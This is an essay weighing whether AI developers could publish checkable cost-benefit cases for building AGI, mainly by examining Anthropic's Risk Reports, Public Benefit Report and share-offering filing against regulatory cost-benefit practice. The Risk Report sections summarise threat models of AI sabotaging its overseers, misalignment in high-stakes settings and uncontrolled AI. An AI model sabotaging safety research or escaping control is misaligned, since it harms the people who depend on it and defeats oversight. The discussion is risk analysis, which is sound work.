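# Could an AI developer publish a checkable cost-benefit case for building AGI?

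## What a cost-benefit case for AGI is and what would make it checkable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and the leaders of all three have said that AI could cause human extinction. A cost-benefit case for building AGI would be a public argument, with numbers where possible, that the expected gains exceed the expected losses compared with stated alternatives. Government agencies prepare similar studies before they issue major rules. It is an open question whether an AI developer could write one that outsiders can check.

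### The demand for an explanation

In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (ABC7 San Francisco, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Anthropic has since warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Keverenge, *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*, 2026). In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Amodei, signed an open letter about the danger of AI development outrunning human control. That September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who reported his remark in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, described the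 companies as still going "full speed ahead". Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observed that most of the people who write such warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI.

Some critics see the companies' warnings as marketing. They argue that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and that fear might bring rules only large incumbents can meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the firms share the worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, but it doesn't explain why they keep building AI,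 since a sincere belief that a product may kill everyone is on its face a reason to stop making it.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* explains how a person can hold that belief and carry on. The builder gets much of the system's profit or usefulness but bears only a tiny share of the loss from extinction, which falls on everybody. Even someone who cares a lot about humanity's future may accept that trade if extinction is uncertain or distant. Competition weakens restraint further, because holding back removes little risk if a rival will build the system anyway. A developer driven by these incentives would behave much like one that had honestly concluded the world is better off with its AGI, so outsiders need to see the reasoning to tell them apart.

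Critics have asked for that reasoning since at least 2023. They wanted each laboratory to say publicly that AGI could cause extinction, name the circumstances that make building it the better course, and list verifiable observations that would make the laboratory stop. A more modest request was for a web page giving the leadership's probabilities, for example, that AI will kill more than a billion people and that the company's own system will do so. The opposing worry was that a laboratory publishing a figure of 10% might lose customers and attract regulators while a competitor dismissed the subject as fearmongering. That worry looks weaker now, because Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation might be 10% to 25%, with no visible harm to Anthropic's business.

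### The arithmetic of a risky decision

The tools come from ordinary decision analysis, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town. If all goes well, the plant will bring benefits worth $100 million. If it explodes, it will bring no benefits and cause $1.9 billion in damage. The company's engineers estimate the chance of an explosion at 1%.

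Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.99 × $100 million minus 0.01 × $1,900 million, or $80 million, so on these figures the plant is worth building.

The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which expected gains and losses are equal. If B is the benefit, L is the loss, and a disaster also forfeits the benefit, the break-even probability is B/(B + L), which here is 100/2,000, or 5%. This figure is useful because people who disagree about how likely an explosion is may still agree that the probability is below 5%.

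The calculation so far assumes that no plant would be built if the company did not build one. The baseline, also called the counterfactual, is what would happen if the company did not build, and it affects the result even when the company's own plant stays the same. Suppose a rival would otherwise build a plant with the same output and a 2% chance of exploding. The rival's plant has an expected value of $60 million, so the company improves matters by only $20 million. If the rival has better engineers and its plant would have a 0.5% chance of exploding, that plant's expected value is $90 million, and the company does $10 million of harm by building first.

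Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe from a technology, across all its developers. Marginal risk is how much one developer changes that probability, given what the others do. If five chemical plants on a river carry a combined 5% chance of an explosion and a sixth raises it to 6%, the absolute risk is 6% and the sixth plant's marginal risk is one percentage point. A company deciding whether to build needs the marginal figure, which can be negative if a careful firm displaces a careless one. But if all six firms publish only their own marginal risk, nearby residents won't learn that the total risk is 6%.

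The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. If the $100 million arrives ten years after the plant opens and all the danger is in the first weeks, then at 3% a year the benefit is worth about $74 million today and the break-even probability falls to 3.8%. At 7% a year, the benefit is worth about $51 million and the break-even probability is 2.6%.

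Standing determines whose gains and losses are counted. If half the damage would fall on a village across the border and the analysis counts only the company's compatriots, the counted loss falls to $950 million and the break-even probability rises to 9.5%. Governments have to make this choice too. In its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, the US government told agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents, and a 2023 draft widened this to include noncitizens living abroad (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

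Extinction is harder to assess this way because it is a tail risk, an outcome of low or unknown probability whose harm is so large that it can dominate the calculation. If the damage from the explosion were a hundred times greater, the break-even probability would drop to about one in 1,900. The decision would then depend on whether the true chance is nearer one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and the records of ordinary plants may be far too short to determine which.

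### Documents that resemble a cost-benefit case

AI developers and their critics already discuss a related document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of such cases for AI, dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective must concern outcomes, so the developer has to argue that the system is safe enough, not just that the design met a standard or that the testers used the best methods.

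A safety case differs from a cost-benefit case because that list leaves out gains and alternatives. If a regulator caps the chance of an explosion at 0.1%, the plant with a 1% chance fails its safety case, even though its expected value is $80 million. Another plant, with a 0.05% chance of exploding and benefits of only $500,000, passes, even though the town would lose about $450,000 in expectation by allowing it. A good safety case would still greatly help anyone writing a cost-benefit case, because it bears directly on the hardest number to estimate.

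A mission statement contributes much less. Someone convinced that OpenAI will fail could still endorse its stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Lists of benefits (cures, abundance, faster growth) leave out the costs. They also tend to overstate the benefits of building now, because most of them would still be available if people built AGI twenty years later and more safely. The benefit to the world of building now is having AGI sooner. That benefit may be very large, since people whom AGI might have saved will die in the meantime. The philosopher Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI by remarking that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

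### Five tests

A cost-benefit case for AGI is checkable if it passes five tests.

1. The developer states the alternatives. "Build or don't build" is too coarse. A developer could also build later, build more slowly, restrict itself to narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures, or stop and press for a joint halt. Leaving out the strongest competitor is the easiest way to make a weak option win.

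2. Every number has a source and a range. Hubinger's "above 10%" is sincere and comes from someone well placed to judge, but a reader cannot see what went into it or how far above 10% the truth might lie. VandeHei and Allen call the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The source may be a dataset, a model or one named person's judgement, so long as the developer says which.

3. An outsider can reproduce the calculation. The developer publishes the formulas along with the inputs, so that a sceptic can replace 1% with 4% and watch what happens to the answer.

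4. Independent reviewers can examine the evidence. Some of it cannot be public, since proof that a model helps people make a pathogen could itself help them. The test therefore asks for access by qualified people whom the developer does not control. There is a model for this in OMB (2005), a bulletin in which the White House budget office required federal agencies to have qualified specialists review important scientific information before release. OMB also made agencies deal with reviewers' conflicts of interest, including ties to regulated businesses.

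5. The developer names in advance a finding that would reverse the conclusion. The chemical company might promise not to open if the pressure valves fail more than once in a thousand trials. Without such a commitment it can answer any bad news by adjusting some other number until the total comes out positive again.

The tests should be applied more strictly when the stakes are higher. In its guidelines on the quality of government information, OMB (2002) held that more important information must meet higher standards, though it acknowledged that quality takes money and effort. A claim that building AGI is worth some risk of extinction would have to meet the highest standard.

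A case can pass the tests and still be wrong. The chemical company might take its 1% from the records of older plants, publish everything and get the arithmetic right, but miss a way the new design fails that no older plant could. The tests also don't stop a developer from choosing values that most people would reject, such as counting only the effects on its own shareholders. They do give other people a chance to find the mistake or object to the values.

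A cost-benefit case can also be correct but uncheckable. A developer might have confidential evidence that a reckless rival is months from building the same system, and might be right that going first lowers the total risk. But if it can't show anyone that evidence, the public can't distinguish its claim from the same claim made by a developer with no evidence.

### The objection from false precision

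Many people, including many who take AI risk seriously and many who do not, think a cost-benefit case for AGI goes wrong as soon as it assigns a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to prioritize among speculative dangers and give little attention to some, such as alien invasion, so a probability needs solid support before it can justify a policy. They most distrust forecasts of unique or rare events in systems that are not purely physical, and the arrival of AGI in human society is such an event.

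titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows what happens when someone tries to do better with data. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far and extending the trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe present systems, and the fear concerns future ones, whose abilities nobody knows and to which society will react in ways nobody can foresee.

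The standard reply is that a decision to build implies a judgement about the probability. A company that goes ahead with the chemical plant, and says it is acting for the good of the town, is behaving as though the chance of an explosion were below 5%. Leaving the figure out of the document only makes that judgement harder to dispute. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe that is too unreliable to justify restricting developers is also too unreliable to support a developer's assurance that the risk is worth taking.

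This reply is sound but limited. It gives only an upper limit on the probability, and it assumes that the builder weighs everyone's gains against everyone's losses. The self-interested builder whom AI Impacts describes could put the probability of extinction at 30% and still go ahead, so the decision to build reveals little about what the builder believes. A person who thinks nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent has no break-even probability. The reply does have force against a developer that claims to act for humanity's benefit because of the expected gains. Such a developer owes the public its break-even probability and its reasons for thinking that the risk is lower.

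Using ranges removes some of the false precision. If the engineers can say only that the chance of an explosion is between 0.5% and 3%, the plant still passes, because the whole range is below 5%. If the range is 0.1% to 20%, the calculation does not determine whether the plant passes, and an honest company would publish that result. The second situation seems more likely for AI. ABC7 San Francisco reported that there is no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely one is. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly add that the ends of the range are also guesses. The calculation would still show which assumption the decision depends on. The developer would then have to base the decision on some rule for acting under ignorance, and to state and defend that rule.

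## What AI developers have published so far to justify their work

Of the large AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to publishing a cost-benefit case. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must include a risk-benefit determination. The version in force since July 2026 states this requirement in one sentence: Anthropic will explain whether, and if so why, it believes the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits".

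Anthropic needed such a determination because of a change it made in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Under that policy, it didn't need to discuss benefits, because it had to stop if it couldn't make the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the commitment, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued. It described this as a future situation to prepare for. But a company that allows itself to proceed at a level of risk it would like the whole industry to avoid owes the public some other reason for proceeding.

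The one-sentence duty goes further than a safety case because it covers benefits as well as risks. But it leaves almost all of the content to Anthropic, which does not have to give a number, name the alternatives it considered or describe a finding that would change its mind. A longer list of duties, including an analysis of benefits, applies only when the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and argues that its own systems add comparatively little. Because Anthropic's staff draft the report, and its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, it matters a great deal whether outsiders can follow the reasoning.

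### How Anthropic rates the risks

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, is more than 100 pages long and covers four threats. An AI system might sabotage the organisation that relies on it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. AI might speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations or helps bring about AI that nobody controls. People with few resources might use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Better-funded teams might use it to make new kinds that are far deadlier than COVID-19.

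By its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating for three of the four and widened "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here roughly means that an AI system is working in a way that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
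| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Readers can see the direction of these changes but not their size. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low" for misalignment. It chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident because its most concrete tests had stopped registering increases in ability. This made it harder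 to judge an unreleased system that the company uses heavily for its own work. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the February rating for automated research had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The August report does contain the skeleton of a calculation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each part,

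risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents,

and the total risk is the sum. As thezvi remarks, this is an accounting identity. It is certainly true, but it helps only someone who can measure the terms.

Anthropic mostly fills in the terms with phrases rather than numbers. It says, for example, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose such misalignment would end in catastrophe if nothing stopped it. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean one in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would work 80% of the time, which makes the risk 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Another might read the phrases as 5% and 55%, which makes the risk 0.05 × 0.45, or about one in 44. The second estimate is more than a hundred times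 the first, though both readings are ordinary uses of the words.

Anthropic published estimates of the risk from new kinds of weapon. According to thezvi, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that any one well-resourced group tries to create something much worse than COVID-19, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of one in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 500. The overall range that thezvi reports, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, is ten times as high, which is consistent with there being ten such groups.

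These figures show how wide a range of risks the word "low" can cover. If such a weapon killed 20 million people, a one-in-20,000 chance would mean 1,000 expected deaths per decade, and a one-in-50 chance would mean 400,000. A cost-benefit case would also need an estimate of how many of those deaths AI adds, because some groups would try without it. thezvi thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low, given the history of accidents, and asks whether the chance of success might depend on how much help the AI provides. He also thinks 2% per decade is enough to make the threat extremely important. Anthropic's published numbers let critics argue in this detail, which a phrase like "very low but not negligible" would not.

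In February Anthropic rated both marginal and absolute risk. It defined absolute risk as the level the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The actual risk is higher if some competitors take fewer precautions.

The ratings also leave out many ordinary harms. Anthropic wrote in February that it focuses on a few catastrophic threats and addresses other harms through its rules for users and its wider research. thezvi found it odd that the August report still left cyberattacks off the list of core threats. A risk report can reasonably limit its scope this way, but a cost-benefit test for society also has to count fraud, break-ins and lost jobs, even if each is small compared with extinction.

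### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

The benefits that Anthropic claimed in February hardly include cures for diseases or faster economic growth, because the company set out to count only its differential impact, meaning what it adds beyond the industry as a whole. This is the correct way to treat a baseline, because if other companies would build equally capable systems anyway, most of the cures will come with or without Anthropic.

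Anthropic claimed credit for putting extra effort into especially valuable uses, such as the life sciences and education, and for developing safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and legislators to require. It also argued that having leading models gives a company credibility it would otherwise lack when informing the public and advising governments.

The February report has some figures for the valuable uses. Nonprofit organisations got discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used certain research tools in the previous 28 days. These figures measure activity, so readers can't tell from them what the scientists discovered or whether a competitor's tools would have served them as well. Anthropic listed examples of the safety practices and the advice, such as published methods for auditing models and its support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI.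 It did not estimate how much any of them had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year, collects many more examples. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the benefit to the wider public but does not prescribe a method for doing so. In the report's web edition, Anthropic describes success as five "pillars": the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares the benefits. Two of the five concern safety, so much of what Anthropic counts as public benefit is again a reduction in the danger from AI.

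In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and gives examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a job that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Security specialists used Claude to find over 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

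These examples are real and specific, unlike most promises about AI, but Anthropic would have to do much more to estimate their benefit. In the pneumonia example, the team hopes the dashboards will help it plan for future surges. If better planning saved one patient in every 1,000 in a surge of that size, it would save 25 lives. If the clinics could have saved 20 of those patients with ordinary software, Claude's contribution would be five lives. Anthropic could make such an estimate, with a wide range, and a health economist could check it.

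A bigger difficulty in using these examples to justify AGI is that existing models produced all of them. If developers stopped making AI more capable tomorrow, people could still have the Ebola reports and the dashboards, so the examples support using today's systems but not building much stronger ones. They do make it more plausible that stronger systems would help too, but someone still has to estimate how much more good those systems would do and what extra risk they would bring.

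Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about the larger gains and the risks in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) turned to the dangers, and explained that the earlier essay had described a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed". A cost-benefit calculation can't assume that. It has to multiply the gains by the probability that humanity avoids the dangers, then subtract the expected losses from those dangers. Neither essay gives that probability.

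Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. Anthropic's examples partly meet that demand, because they concern clinics and software security as well as growth, but they don't meet it on risk. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment in August, and it cited the flaws that Claude had helped defenders find in the *Public Benefit Report*, whereas a cost-benefit case would count both in the same total.

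### The verdict and what it depends on

The February determination is two sentences long, 69 words in all. Anthropic says it believes the risks are low for each of its priority threats, but calls the effect of its work on the speed of AI development a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". It then concludes that its development and deployment of AI "to date" pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities". A stray "while" leaves the second sentence without a main clause, which suggests the paragraph may not have been edited closely. The executive summary repeats the conclusion but omits the caveat about speed.

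Anthropic acknowledges that by building powerful models it may help other developers build theirs sooner. They can train on Claude's outputs, in violation of its terms of service, or infer from Anthropic's models how to make progress. Commercial success also draws investment into the whole industry. Anthropic is unsure whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster development leaves less time to research systems that are capable enough to study but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to prepare. But Anthropic suggests that it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and might mean that advanced AI arrives while computing hardware is scarcer and before developers adopt training methods more likely to produce dangerous goals.

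A little algebra shows why the speed of development matters so much. Let *d* be the probability of catastrophe that Anthropic's own systems add directly, *a* the probability it adds by accelerating other developers, and *s* the probability it removes through research, example and advice. Let *G* be the value of the other good it does, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. Anthropic's work passes the test if

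*G* > *L* × (*d* + *a* − *s*).

When *L* is the loss of everyone, *G* matters little unless the bracket is extremely small. Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.01 percentage points, *s* is 0.5 points, and *a* could be anything from −0.5 to 1 point. Then Anthropic's existence might lower the probability of catastrophe by as much as 0.99 points or raise it by as much as 0.51 points. Doubling *d* would barely change either figure, yet most of the February report is about *d*.

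Anthropic kept its benefits section brief, explaining that it "may become more load-bearing" if the risks from its systems rise. This makes sense for direct risk, since a company whose products endanger hardly anyone doesn't need to defend them at length. But it doesn't apply to acceleration, because a developer can hasten the arrival of dangerous AI while its own current models are harmless. By the time its direct risk is high, the acceleration will already have happened.

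By August, Anthropic rated the direct risks higher than before. Benzinga reported that the company still judged its models to pass its "societal cost-benefit test", while acknowledging that the balance could shift as its systems become more capable. According to thezvi, the new examples in the benefits section include a delayed and restricted release for one powerful model, a refusal to let customers use Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and work on the welfare of AI systems. He reads Anthropic as arguing that these benefits together should offset its part in advancing AI capabilities. He gave several of the claims some credit and could see both sides, but thought that a lot depends on how the company behaves later. He also pointed out that Anthropic cannot be objective about itself.

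It is unclear why Anthropic's conclusion did not change. In February, the benefits may have outweighed the risks by so much that a modest rise in risk made no difference. The benefits may also have grown, or the conclusion may not depend on the ratings at all. If Anthropic published a break-even probability, readers could distinguish between these explanations because they could see how far the risk had moved towards that threshold.

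Anthropic also has not named a finding that would turn a pass into a fail. It wrote in February that it doesn't want to preserve its position at the front of the industry "at all costs", which implies a limit, but it did not specify one. An appendix to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes them as "necessarily high-level and limited" and warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether they apply. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing development in other cases as well. These passages show that the company regards stopping as possible, but an outsider could not use them to predict when it would stop.

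Anthropic has also revised the policy often. It issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and four more versions by July, and the August report used new definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic intends the policy to change as it learns. thezvi accepts that developers won't adopt strict rules if they can never loosen them, but he thinks a developer should need a much stronger reason than it now does to change a threshold, especially when a model is about to cross it. Stating in advance which finding would decide a cost-benefit case likewise does little good if the developer can redefine that finding when it arrives.

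Even a perfect version of this determination would address a narrower question than whether to build AGI. It covers only what Anthropic had done by the date of the report, with the models it had then. thezvi would have liked the August report to project the risks from future models as well. Because Anthropic counts only what it adds to the industry, a pass means at most that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race than without it, which could be true even if the world would be better off with no race.

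### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's strongest language about danger appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 to register shares for sale to the public. The company warned prospective shareholders about existential risk and said its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported.

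American securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the important risks to the investment. Shareholders can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers have a strong reason to include a danger but little reason to estimate its probability. A long list of risks shows that the company recognises them, but not that anyone has compared them with the benefits to society.

Investors' interests also differ from the public's. In the chemical plant example, the benefit is $100 million and an explosion would cost $1.9 billion. If the company's investors collected the whole benefit and could lose only their shares, worth $300 million, they would break even at an explosion probability of 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. The town as a whole breaks even at 5%. A prospectus could accurately describe a 15% risk of explosion, and investors could sensibly buy shares, even though the town's expected losses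 would far exceed its expected gains. Extinction would kill the shareholders too, which brings their interests closer to everyone else's, but an investor deciding whether to buy need not count the lives of people who own no shares.

Anthropic did give investors one argument about the public good. The Associated Press reported that the company presented the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks it believes AI poses. This resembles the reasoning in the February determination that staying among the leading developers allows Anthropic to make AI safer. The money helps only if Anthropic removes more risk than it adds, directly and by spurring on its competitors, and neither argument shows that it does.

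### What other developers have offered

OpenAI's chief executive has made a cost-benefit argument more openly than Anthropic has, but about smaller harms. In October 2026, replying to Anthropic's call for slower development, Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them, as reported by Revell (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Much of this is reasonable. Societies tolerate telephone fraud and road deaths for the sake of telephones and cars, and they can see both the harm and the benefit while they decide. But a society that accepts harms like scams, which happen often enough to count and respond to, does not commit itself to accepting a risk of extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it.

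In a 2023 essay about OpenAI's plans for AGI, Altman wrote that misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could do grievous harm to the world. He also argued that society neither could nor should stop developing AGI forever, because the potential gains are so great. Most of OpenAI's critics could accept this argument. A permanent ban is the easiest alternative to argue against, since it gives up every future benefit, and the argument does not address the proposal to wait ten or twenty years and build AGI when people know how to control it.

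Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's aims in a short public letter in July 2025. He hoped to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals. He acknowledged that the technology would raise new safety concerns, and promised to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models to release openly. He did not try to estimate the benefits or the risks.

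In a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, Google DeepMind's researchers named both large benefits and the possibility of harm severe enough to threaten humanity, then concentrated on ways to prevent the harm. They said that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. That is a creditable position, but it leaves open how society could decide without the figures. In the same year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk-management framework with numerical pass marks for some tests of its models. These are easier to check than Anthropic's qualitative descriptions, but a pass mark on a test of honesty or of refusing dangerous requests is not a probability of catastrophe, so the framework is closer to a safety case than to a cost-benefit case.

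### The documents against the five tests

None of this material passes all five tests, and most of it was never meant to. Anthropic's Risk Reports do best, partly because outsiders have examined some of the evidence. METR assessed a section of the February report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal text, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it did not do so.

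| Document or statement | Alternatives | Sourced numbers with ranges | Reproducible calculation | Independent review | Finding that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report | Partly: compares staying at the frontier with leaving it | Not for the verdict; risk ratings in words | No | Partly: METR reviewed one section | No |
| August Risk Report | Partly: again considers the benefits of staying at the frontier | Partly: ranges for new kinds of weapon | Partly: a formula with few numbers in it | Partly: Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed one section | No; Anthropic grants that the balance could shift |
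| *Public Benefit Report*, foreword and pillars | No | Counts of activity, without ranges | No | No | No |
| Share-offering filing | The law does not require them | The law does not require probabilities | The law does not require one | Regulators check disclosure, not the merits of building AI | The law does not require one |
| Altman's October argument | Partly: opposes slower development | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

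## What governments require when costs and benefits must be justified

US government agencies work from much longer instructions for weighing costs and benefits than Anthropic, whose instructions to itself for a risk-benefit determination are one sentence long. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed on September 30, 1993, a federal agency should adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also write a regulatory impact analysis, a formal study of the rule's costs and benefits. OMB, the White House budget office, explains how to write one in a guidance document called Circular A-4.

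OMB issued Circular A-4 in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023 with a version about twice as long. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025, according to OMB's *Regulatory Matters* page. In February 2025 OMB withdrew the new version and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 circular and the executive order are both still in force in late 2026, and OMB cited the order when publishing the *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026).

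The two versions of the circular differ most in the values they give agencies. The 2023 version dropped the 7% discount rate that agencies had used alongside 3%, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explained. It also expanded the guidance on who gains and who loses, but kept the same basic steps. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, calls the circular "a durable framework". An AI developer could borrow the steps with some confidence, but it shouldn't present either set of discount rates as the government's settled view.

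### A regulatory impact analysis, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to require a second pressure valve at 50 chemical plants like the one beside the town. Each plant has a 1% chance of a $1.9 billion explosion.

The agency first has to explain why the country needs a rule. Here, the owners keep the profits while the neighbours suffer most of the damage from explosions, so the owners spend too little on preventing them.

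Next it sets the baseline. If insurers will make ten of the plants fit the valve anyway, the rule's benefits come only from the other 40. The expected damage at those 40 plants is 40 × 1% × $1.9 billion, or $760 million.

The agency then compares its preferred rule with alternatives, including a stricter and a more lenient one.

| Option | Cut in the chance of an explosion | Damage avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
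|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | One fifth | $152 million | $20 million | $132 million |
| Second valve | Half | $380 million | $160 million | $220 million |
| Automatic shutdown system | Four fifths | $608 million | $480 million | $128 million |

All three options are better than doing nothing, so an agency that examined only the shutdown system could truthfully report that the system's benefits exceed its costs. But compared with the valve, the shutdown system costs $320 million more and avoids only $228 million more in damage.

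To get those totals, the agency had to count physical effects and price them. For example, an explosion might kill 100 people and destroy $900 million of property. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so the deaths would add $1 billion to the cost.

Some effects have no credible price. If an explosion would also poison a river, the 2003 circular lets the agency use break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, to work out how large the unpriced effect would have to be to change the answer. The shutdown system falls $92 million short of the valve but prevents 0.12 more explosions on average, so it becomes the better choice if poisoning the river is worse than losing about $767 million. People who can't put a price on the river may still be able to judge whether the harm would exceed that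 amount. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the 2023 version revised the guidance on effects without a price. That version kept break-even analysis as an option.

The agency must also account for its uncertainty about the 1% figure. Both versions of the circular favour assigning probabilities to the possible values over using a single best guess, and the 2003 version calls for a formal analysis of this kind when a rule's economic effects exceed $1 billion a year. Suppose engineers see a one-in-four chance that the true figure is 0.1%, an even chance of 1%, and a one-in-four chance of 3%. The valve rule would then produce a net loss of $122 million, a net gain of $220 million or a net gain of $980 million, respectively. Its expected net benefit is about $325 million, and the agency should report the one-in-four chance of a loss along with that average.

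When the science doesn't support even rough probabilities, the 2003 circular allows an agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The agency may also treat waiting for better data as a separate alternative, provided it counts the costs of delay.

The agency then reports who gains and who pays, and sends the draft to OMB, which normally has up to 90 days to review it and can send it back with written reasons. After that review, the agency publishes the proposal and its analysis, usually takes comments for about 60 days, revises both documents and submits the final rule to OMB for another review. A plant owner who thinks the 1% is too high, or a neighbour who thinks it is too low, can therefore challenge it before the rule takes effect.

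### How accurate these analyses have been

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The predicted total costs were too high for 12 of the rules and too low for six, often because a rule had reduced emissions by a different amount than the agency expected. A lower cost than predicted could therefore mean that the benefits were also lower than predicted.

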